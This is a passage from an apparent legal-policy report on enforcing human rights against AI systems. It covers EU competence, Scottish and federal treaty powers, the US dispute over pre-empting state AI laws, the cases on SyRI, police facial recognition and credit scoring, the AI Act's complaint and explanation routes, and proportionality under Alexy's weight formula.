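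The AI Convention has no court that could compete with the Court of Justice, which helps explain why the EU could ratify it within two years of signing. The Council of the EU also based its decision to sign on Article 114, so the EU used its power to regulate the internal market to join a human-rights treaty.

Competence also explains why no EU country has signed the AI Convention separately. Only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules, such as the AI Act. The restriction can also apply to votes in international bodies. In January 2026, Wahl reports, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by voting at a UN commission against the agreed EU position on classifying cannabis.

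### Scotland's children's rights law

The UK Parliament can legislate on anything, including AI and human rights. The Scottish Parliament has narrower powers because the Scotland Act 1998 reserves some subjects to Westminster and prevents the Scottish Parliament from changing some of the Act's own provisions, including section 28(7), which preserves the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland.

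In March 2021 the Scottish Parliament unanimously passed a bill to incorporate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The bill's drafters went as far as they thought they could. It would be unlawful for public authorities to breach the convention. Courts would have to read statutes compatibly with it where possible, and could strike down incompatible older statutes and declare newer ones incompatible. These powers extended to Westminster statutes on subjects that the Scottish Parliament controls, such as schools.

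The UK government's law officers referred four provisions to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously against the provisions in October 2021. The court objected that Scottish courts could alter or disapply what Westminster had enacted, which would limit the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland. Even a declaration that a Westminster statute was incompatible with the convention would put pressure on Parliament to change it. The court did not object to incorporating the convention itself.

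The duty on public authorities failed for a different reason. The Scottish Government accepted that the duty's plain words covered functions outside the Scottish Parliament's control, but asked the judges to read them more narrowly, as the Scotland Act tells courts to do where possible. The Supreme Court refused because the parliament had deliberately used sweeping words, and because people should be able to learn their legal duties from a statute without waiting for judges to narrow it case by case.

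The Scottish Parliament passed a narrower version in December 2023. It became law in January 2024 and took effect that July. The duty to respect children's rights now applies only when an authority acts under the Scottish Parliament's own legislation or under common law. The courts' powers over statutes no longer cover Acts of the UK Parliament.

Suppose a Scottish council buys an AI tool and uses it to rank parents' requests for places at a popular school outside their area, and to flag pupils who may need extra help with learning. The main rules on school places are in the Education (Scotland) Act 1980, which Westminster passed. The rules on extra help are in an Act that the Scottish Parliament passed in 2004. In both cases, staff follow the tool's score without asking for the child's views, which Article 12 of the children's convention requires them to take into account.

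A child who misses out on extra help can use the 2024 Act to argue in court that the council ignored her right to a hearing. A child who misses out on a school place cannot, even if the same council used the same software and also failed to listen to her. She would have to rely on other law, such as the Human Rights Act 1998, discrimination law or data-protection law, none of which gives her all the rights in the children's convention. Before suing, a child's lawyer therefore has to find out which parliament enacted the power the council used.

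The Scottish Parliament could close this gap by replacing the 1980 rules with its own, since it is responsible for schools. It could not easily impose duties like the AI Act's on the company that made the tool, because Westminster is responsible for product safety and data protection. This division of powers leaves Scotland with a rights-based duty on the council but little power to control the risks in the product.

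### Treaties and federal powers

In a federation, a national government may sign a treaty on subjects that belong to its states or provinces. Canada, Australia and the United States differ on whether the treaty then lets the national legislature make laws on those subjects.

In Canada, ratifying a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over provincial subjects. In 1935 the federal government ratified three international labour conventions, and parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to implement them. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck the laws down in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937 because employment contracts were a provincial subject and the treaties did not change that. If Canada ratified the AI Convention, each province would have to implement it for its own schools, hospitals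 and welfare offices. Article 33 of the convention allows federal states a reservation that suits this arrangement.

Canada's federal parliament has to rely on some other power, and its choice shapes the law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that lapsed in January 2025, would have regulated international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, with the heaviest duties on "high-impact" ones. This was risk regulation based on a trade power, much like the EU's. Parliament could also use its criminal-law power. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by five votes to four, a federal law that makes it a crime to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract. A federal ban on certain uses of AI might be upheld on the same basis, but a detailed system of documentation and testing would be harder to present as criminal law.

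Australia's constitution gives its federal parliament power over "external affairs", and the High Court has interpreted this to include carrying out treaties. *Koowarta v Bjelke-Petersen* (1982) arose after Queensland blocked the sale of a cattle-station lease to an Aboriginal group. The court voted four to three to uphold the federal Racial Discrimination Act, which implements a UN treaty. A year later, again by four to three, it let the federal government stop a dam in Tasmania under the World Heritage Convention.

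The High Court held in 1996 that a federal law based on a treaty must be a reasonable means of carrying out the treaty, and that the treaty must be specific enough to direct what governments should do. Australia helped negotiate the AI Convention but has not signed it. If Australia joined, the convention's vagueness could make it a weaker source of federal power. Queensland could argue that a duty to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures directs very little. The federal government could point to firmer clauses, such as the duty to provide procedural safeguards.

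In the United States, the leading case on whether a treaty can extend Congress's power to make laws is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower federal courts had held that Congress had no power to protect migratory birds, which they regarded as a state matter. The federal government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld the new law, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them otherwise. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) later confirmed that a treaty cannot override the constitution's protection of individual rights.

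*Bond v. United States* (2014) made this power less certain. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. The majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly intended the law to reach such a local crime. Three justices would have decided that question, and two of them would have rejected the reasoning of *Missouri v. Holland*.

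The treaty power matters less for AI in the United States than it would in Canada, because Congress could pass something like the AI Act under its power to regulate interstate commerce, which includes nearly all commercial software. Rights laws can be harder to justify under the commerce power. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a federal right for victims of gender-motivated violence to sue their attackers, because the violence was not economic activity. A right to sue over a commercial AI service would be easier to defend. The Biden administration signed the AI Convention in 2024, but ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which has not voted on it.

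### The US dispute over state AI laws

Congress has the power to pass a general AI law but has not done so, and American states have therefore written their own. The federal government now wants to block some of those laws. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone other than Congress can pre-empt state law.

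In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to look for ways to override or discourage those laws. Its main argument was that fifty different sets of rules burden companies, especially small ones. The EU used a similar argument about its member states to justify the AI Act, but it replaced diverging national rules with common duties, while the order came with no federal law to replace the state ones.

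Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump's executive order had blocked state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, maintains that no agency can repeal one alone either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

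Past rulings mostly support EPIC, though an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power to do so. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court reviewed the FCC's decision to drop its strict rules on internet providers and forbid states to write their own. The court struck down the general ban on state rules because the FCC had pointed to no law that allowed it. An agency that claimed to override state AI laws would have to find that power in statutes Congress wrote before modern AI existed.

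The Justice Department can also argue that a state law violates the constitution by burdening trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. The court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. A state that sets rules for AI systems used on its own residents can rely on that ruling, though a law controlling how a company trains its models in another state might be more vulnerable.

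Colorado shows that political pressure can matter without a court ruling. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which combined a risk tier with a right to equal treatment. The executive order singled out the law on the grounds that it could force AI models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. The law's defenders could reply that a model may accurately reflect past decisions that were discriminatory. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the Colorado law.

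Courts have so far ruled on particular state laws, and none appears to have held that the executive order itself overrides one. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes. He held that a 1996 federal statute, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, pre-empted it. He also struck down a related California law for violating the constitutional right to free speech, which here protected the people who make deepfakes. In another case, a federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported, and found that the balance of harms weighed heavily in the state's favour. That test is about what should happen while a case continues, so the ruling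 does not settle whether the ban is valid.

Congress could end much of the uncertainty. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a later, bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Congress had not enacted a general pre-emption law by early December 2026.

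Pairing federal duties with a ban on state laws makes the draft legally stronger than a ban alone. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. It can override state law by regulating private companies or by giving them a federal right to act free of state rules. The draft's duties on developers would help it pass that test.

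The draft would also change the mix of rights-based and risk-based laws. Catastrophic risk would become a federal matter, while states could probably still regulate how employers, landlords and welfare offices use AI, since those laws do not target the development of models. A state would keep most of its freedom to give rejected job applicants the right to sue, but it could no longer make the model's developer test for bias during training.

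## What can an affected person enforce?

In Europe, a person harmed by an AI system can usually sue a public body for violating her human rights, and can sue companies under data-protection or discrimination law. The AI Act gives her fewer claims of her own. She can report a breach to an authority and, after certain decisions, ask for an explanation. But the authority can do things that no claimant can, such as inspecting the developer's files without a lawsuit and taking a system off the market for everyone.

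### Welfare fraud and the SyRI judgment

The city's welfare program closely resembles a real system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked records that different agencies held on people's work, taxes, housing, property and past penalties. It gave points for each suspicious circumstance, with more for less common ones, and treated a total above a fixed threshold as a potential hit. Officials reviewed the hits, and the minister could then issue a "risk report" that marked someone for investigation. The government could keep a report for two years without telling the person.

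Several civil-society organisations and two writers sued the state over SyRI in March 2018, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against it. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to interfere with private life, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But the law did not reveal the indicators, the scoring model or how officials had tested them. The state told the judges it had validated the model but did not show them the validation. A resident therefore could not defend herself against a report, and the judges could not rule out that SyRI was singling out poor people or immigrants. By the time of the hearing, the government had used it only in so-called problem districts. The court held that the law did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 of the ECHR, on private life, requires, and declared the SyRI provisions not binding.

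The state lost the SyRI case because it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The judges did not have to find that SyRI had wronged any particular person. In the welfare example, a claimant could also argue that the safeguards were inadequate without knowing that the program had wrongly flagged 700 people.

However, the court refused to hear the two writers because they could not show that SyRI had ever processed their data, and a possibility that it had was not enough. Few residents could have proved that their data had been processed, since the government did not tell people when it had scored them. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the people or general interests they represent.

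The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets certain partnerships of public bodies pool data against crime and fraud, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". The judgment had left room for such a law because the court objected to SyRI's secrecy and weak checks, which new legislation can try to fix.

### Police facial recognition

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. He lost in the High Court, but in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal found three breaches of the law:

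- The police's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data-protection impact assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the rules met Article 8.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law required.

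Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court thought its effect on him was negligible, and that it did not become weightier because the cameras had also scanned many other people. The two foundations differ here, since a risk regulator would normally add up small effects across a population. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and later resumed using the cameras.

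*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record or disclose it. The European Court inferred that they had, because they identified him quickly and the government did not clearly deny it. It found violations of private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus costs. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, and its law forbids enforcing European Court judgments that became final after 15 March of that year.

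The main ruling of 2026 shows how police forces can adapt. In February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking past a police deployment of live facial recognition near London Bridge. The software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed the claim in April. They held that the policy, unlike the one in *Bridges*, included clear criteria for watchlists and locations, and approval by senior officers.

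The case concerned a policy that the police adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson, so the ruling did not decide whether the stop was lawful. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and did not rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges. A risk regulator would have started with the expert reports on how widely the cameras reached and how well they worked, but the judges refused to admit them because neither point would show whether the policy was lawful.

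Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) argues that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026) reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal would follow, but no appeal ruling appears to have come by early December. Meanwhile, the police are using the technology more. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of the year.

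### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

The GDPR has given people more precise tools than the ECHR, and they can also use these tools against companies. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and roughly how scoring worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA did not make the final decision.

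The ruling concerned private contracts, but its reasoning suggests that a city cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a caseworker approve whatever the welfare program recommends. The city would need a national law that authorises the scoring and includes suitable safeguards. The German government responded with a bill on credit scoring, which lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. SCHUFA later announced a simpler score with twelve published criteria.

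*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the two interests. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally allowed companies to refuse access on that ground.

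A welfare claimant could use this ruling to find out, for example, that her two changes of address had pushed her over the threshold. She might also discover that the program had used her country of birth, which would give her grounds for a discrimination claim. The European Commission's pending proposal to amend the GDPR, as published in November 2025, would let organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If authorities interpret this exception broadly, claimants preparing a lawsuit could lose their best source of evidence.

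### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, each EU member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products that are already on sale. The authority can demand a provider's technical documentation and training data, and under stricter conditions its source code. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually within 15 working days. Under Article 82, it must also order measures against a high-risk system that complies with every requirement but still threatens fundamental rights. This could matter to the 20 claimants whom the improved welfare program still flags each year, since the company could not defend the program just by showing that it complies.

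Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to the authority, even if the breach has not affected them. A journalist, a rival company or an employee could do so. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision, or to an appeal if the authority does not act.

The GDPR is much stricter on authorities. A data-protection authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and tell the person about its progress or outcome within three months. If it doesn't, the person can take it to court. On the same day as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice ruled in a related case that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include a similar right to a court remedy in the AI Act, but the final text left it out. National administrative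 law may still give a complainant a remedy against an inactive authority.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that deployers make using the output of most Annex III systems. A person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is broader than the GDPR's right to an explanation in one respect, because it applies even if a human made the decision with only modest help from the software. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the high-risk classification, so a welfare claimant probably cannot use it before December 2027.

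Article 77 lets equality bodies, data-protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems when they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal routed document requests through that authority, which would save companies from answering several authorities but add a step before an equality body could see the evidence. These bodies will have little to request until providers have to write the documentation.

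### Fines and the authorities that impose them

Under Article 99, a company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for neglecting risk management, while a small one with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €150,000.

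Fines go to public budgets, not to the victims. Each member state decides whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the city might face no fine. Article 86 is not among the duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities. Spain had already created a dedicated AI agency. Italy gave most of the work to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, while Finland divided supervision among existing regulators. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act by early December 2026.

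Data-protection authorities have done most of the enforcement so far. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing the nationality of childcare benefit applicants in an unlawful and discriminatory way. In 2024 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from pictures on the internet, €30.5 million.

The British case against Clearview shows how long such enforcement can take. The UK regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in 2025. According to Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, the Court of Appeal took up territorial scope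 in October 2026, with Privacy International intervening. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that the deletion order could end its business. No judgment appears to have followed by early December, more than four years after the fine.

### Compensation and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

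In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. Ordinary negligence law requires a claimant to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. With AI, the evidence for that link is often inside a system that only the defendant understands. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed the causal link if the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. The defendant could still have disproved the link.

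The proposal was modest, since the claimant would still have had to prove the breach and her damage. Industry groups nevertheless objected that it would add uncertainty on top of the AI Act, while consumer groups wanted liability without proof of fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

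Some of the same help is available under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Claimants do not need to prove fault, and courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causal link in some circumstances. But the directive compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and lost data. It excludes claims that rest only on discrimination, an invasion of privacy or a loss of income, such as three weeks of lost benefits.

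People might still be able to sue for a breach of the AI Act itself. In *Muñoz* (2002), British inspectors had not acted on a Spanish fruit company's complaint that a rival was selling grapes under the wrong variety names. The Court of Justice held that the company could enforce the EU regulation on grape quality in a civil court. In *Schmitt* (2017), however, a woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The court accepted that the EU's rules on medical devices protect patients, but held that this did not by itself entitle them to compensation from the certifier. National law determined whether they had a claim.

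Like the grape rules, the AI Act is a regulation, and its stated aims include protecting fundamental rights. A company could reply that lawmakers considered stronger personal remedies and chose a complaint procedure instead. The answer will depend on whether a court finds that duties such as those in Article 9 are owed to the people a system scores or only to the public at large.

Consumer organisations have a clearer route, because they can enforce the AI Act under the EU's directive on collective actions if a breach harms or may harm many consumers. This could help people whom an insurer's system overcharges, but probably not the welfare claimants, because a city paying benefits is not a trader dealing with consumers.

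### The routes compared

| Route | Who can bring it | Against whom | When | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights claim | People the measure affects; in some countries, interest groups | The state or a public body | After an interference, sometimes against a law in general; in Strasbourg, within four months of the final national ruling | An interference with a right, which the state must then justify | A declaration, an order to stop, sometimes damages |
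| GDPR claim | Anyone whose data an organisation handles | The organisation, public or private | While it holds the data; national time limits for compensation | A breach; for compensation, also damage and a causal link | Access, explanation, correction, erasure, compensation |
| Discrimination claim | The person treated worse; in some countries, equality bodies | Employers, service providers, many public bodies | After the treatment, often within months | Facts suggesting discrimination, which the other side must then disprove | Compensation, sometimes a change of practice |
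| AI Act complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | Nobody directly; the authority investigates | Once the duty applies, even before harm | Grounds to suspect a breach | Nothing personally; the authority may order a correction, withdrawal or fine |
| AI Act explanation (Article 86) | A person adversely affected by a decision | The deployer | After the decision, probably from December 2027 | That the decision relied on a listed high-risk system and affected her significantly | An explanation |
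| Collective action over the AI Act | Approved consumer organisations | Companies | Once the duty applies | A breach that harms or may harm consumers collectively | An order to stop, redress |
| Product liability | A person with injury, property damage or lost data | The manufacturer, including a software company | For products sold from 9 December 2026, normally within three years of learning of the harm | A defect, damage and a causal link, with some presumptions | Compensation |

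### Does litigation come too late?

The usual objections to relying on rights are that lawsuits are slow and costly, and that they come after the harm. Bridges won more than two and a half years after the first scan, and Glukhin almost four years after his arrest. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE told a hearing in December 2025 that Britain had seen only one court case about police facial recognition despite its wide use, which she blamed on the time and cost of judicial review (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). There has since been a second, the Thompson case.

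A more basic reason, Lefley said, is that people cannot complain about a system they do not know about. British police need not tell an arrested person that facial recognition contributed to the case against them. Data-protection law requires organisations to tell people about decisions that software makes alone, but she said people had no matching right when software only informs a human decision.

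Louise Hooper, a barrister at the same hearing, argued that it is risk-based law that regulates backwards, because lawmakers list uses that have already caused harm and then wait for the next ones. This is a fair criticism of fixed lists such as Annex III. Courts applied rights law to SyRI and to live facial recognition before any legislature had written an AI statute, but only because someone sued. The SyRI case shows that organisations need not wait for a proven victim if national law lets them bring the lawsuit.

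ECHR rights reach private companies only indirectly. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had dismissed an engineer after reading his personal messages. Ten years after the dismissal, the Strasbourg court held that Romania's courts had failed in their positive obligation to protect his privacy, and the state paid only €1,365 towards his costs. But data-protection and discrimination law bind companies directly, as the SCHUFA case showed. EU discrimination law also makes discrimination easier to prove, because once a claimant shows facts that suggest it, the company has to disprove it. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* calls for a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination in Britain. British equality law already shifts the burden once a claimant has shown such facts, so the proposal would help most if it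 removed that preliminary step.

### Can regulators afford to act?

Administrative enforcement spares people the cost of suing, but it depends on the authority's budget and on the government that sets it. On 4 February 2026 three British regulators described their resources to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said that its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum for its legal duties, and had not changed since. She put the cut at 35 percent over ten years, with a small increase expected for the coming year. The £17.1 million comes to about 25 pence a year for each resident of Great Britain and has to cover all of the EHRC's work on equality and human rights. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review,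 but she said it had not done so with the EHRC.

Other regulators were better equipped. Ofcom, which enforces online-safety law, had around 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI and machine learning, but it had to supervise an estimated 150,000 online services. The data-protection regulator said that it had enough powers and would soon gain more, including the power to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. None of the three can refuse approval to a new AI product. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators do work that touches on AI, and much of their enforcement is reactive.

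Stephenson's examples support her claim that the EHRC is short of money, though the agency has an interest in saying so. Britain's tax authority tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after moving abroad, but in 63 percent of the cases it flagged, they had not permanently left. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come back by land through the Republic. Few parents would go to court over a few weeks of child benefit, so a regulator is better placed than a judge to catch this kind of error. Yet she described social security as one of the less well regulated areas, and one where the EHRC could do more with more funding.

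Stephenson's other example shows how the two systems can support each other. Uber Eats's facial-recognition check failed to recognise a Black driver, so he could not log in to work. He could not have afforded to sue without the EHRC's support, and the company settled in 2024. A public body with enough money can make an individual right usable. The right to sue does not depend on the government's goodwill, but the EHRC can lose interest in supporting claims, because the government that sets its budget also runs many of the systems that people complain about.

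The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that gaps between regulators leave people without redress. It wants its proposed AI regulator to be the central contact for complaints, according to UK Parliament. It also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI systems that significantly affect people and to give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of the purpose, as quoted by Rijo. That disclosure might help the welfare claimant more than a new right to sue, since she would at least know there was a score to challenge.

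## How are rights traded off under each foundation?

A court or regulator deciding a dispute has to weigh a person's right against what the AI system achieves. A judge and a risk assessor can disagree about the same program, mostly because they count different things.

### Absolute and qualified rights

A few rights are absolute, which means no benefit to anyone else can justify interfering with them. In 2002 police in Frankfurt threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they believed the boy he had taken might still be alive. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), the Strasbourg court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which the ECHR forbids whatever the motive.

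Even when a right is absolute, a court may estimate how likely a violation is, but it may not weigh the violation against a benefit. In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi to Tunisia, where a court had sentenced him in his absence to 20 years for terrorism offences. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether he faced a "real risk" of ill-treatment there, but refused to weigh that risk against the danger he might pose to Italians.

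Most of the rights that AI systems affect are qualified, so a state may interfere with them for a good enough reason. Article 8 of the ECHR, on private life, allows an interference that has a basis in law, pursues one of the aims the article lists and is "necessary in a democratic society". The economic well-being of the country is one of those aims, so a government can defend fraud checks on that ground. Discrimination law is stricter. A state may treat people differently if it has an objective and reasonable justification, but *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007) confirms that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin.

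Qualified rights also have a core that a state may not remove. Article 52 of the Charter requires any limit on a right to respect its "essence", and a judge who finds that a law violates the essence does not need to weigh the right against other interests. When the Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014, it found the essence of privacy intact because telecoms companies had to keep records of calls but not their content, so it went on to consider proportionality. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of privacy. Companies can invoke the same protection. In the Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers state that the new bans on sexual images respect the essence of free expression and of the freedom to run a business.

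The Strasbourg court also leaves national authorities some room for judgment, known as the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), it accepted a British conviction over a schoolbook with a chapter on sex, partly because European countries had no common view of morals. The margin tends to be wide on social and economic policy. It narrows when a measure affects an intimate part of someone's life or when most European countries agree on the issue. In *S. and Marper*, the DNA case, the court said that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A city could therefore expect some leeway in how it polices benefits, but much less if its program singled out an ethnic minority.

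### The four steps of proportionality

Once a court finds that a measure interferes with a qualified right and has a legal basis, it usually applies a four-step proportionality test. A measure that fails any step is unlawful. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy illustrates the last three steps in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

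1. **Legitimate aim.** The state must pursue a goal that can justify limiting a right. Governments seldom fail here. The Dutch court that rejected SyRI accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a good reason.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve the aim. A German law made people who wanted only a falconry licence pass a shooting test. The court struck the rule down because the test did nothing to make them better falconers.
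3. **Necessity.** No milder measure may work equally well. Germany banned certain sweets made of puffed rice, such as Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court struck the ban down because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must outweigh the damage to the right. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. The first phrase, one of a series of jokes on people's names, did him only moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. The second humiliated him, and the court let damages for it stand.

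Suitability and necessity rule out only needless restrictions on rights. The falconers could skip the shooting test, and the sweet makers could use a label, without anyone else losing anything. Rights are traded off at the last step. For this step Alexy proposes a "law of balancing", under which the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

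### Alexy's weight formula

Critics regard the last step as guesswork. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standards for weighing and so do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared a balancing test to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Alexy's reply in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) is a formula that sets out what a judge has to decide:

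Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letter *i* marks the right that the measure limits, and *j* marks the right or goal that the measure serves.

- Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right. Iⱼ is how much the other side would lose if the state did not interfere.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two sides, meaning their importance apart from the case. Life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. Equal weights cancel out.
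- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the evidence about the effects on each side.
- Wᵢⱼ is the result. Above 1, the right prevails. Below 1, the measure stands. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

Alexy sets the I and W values at 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliable evidence counts as 1, plausible evidence as ½, and evidence that is merely not evidently false as ¼.

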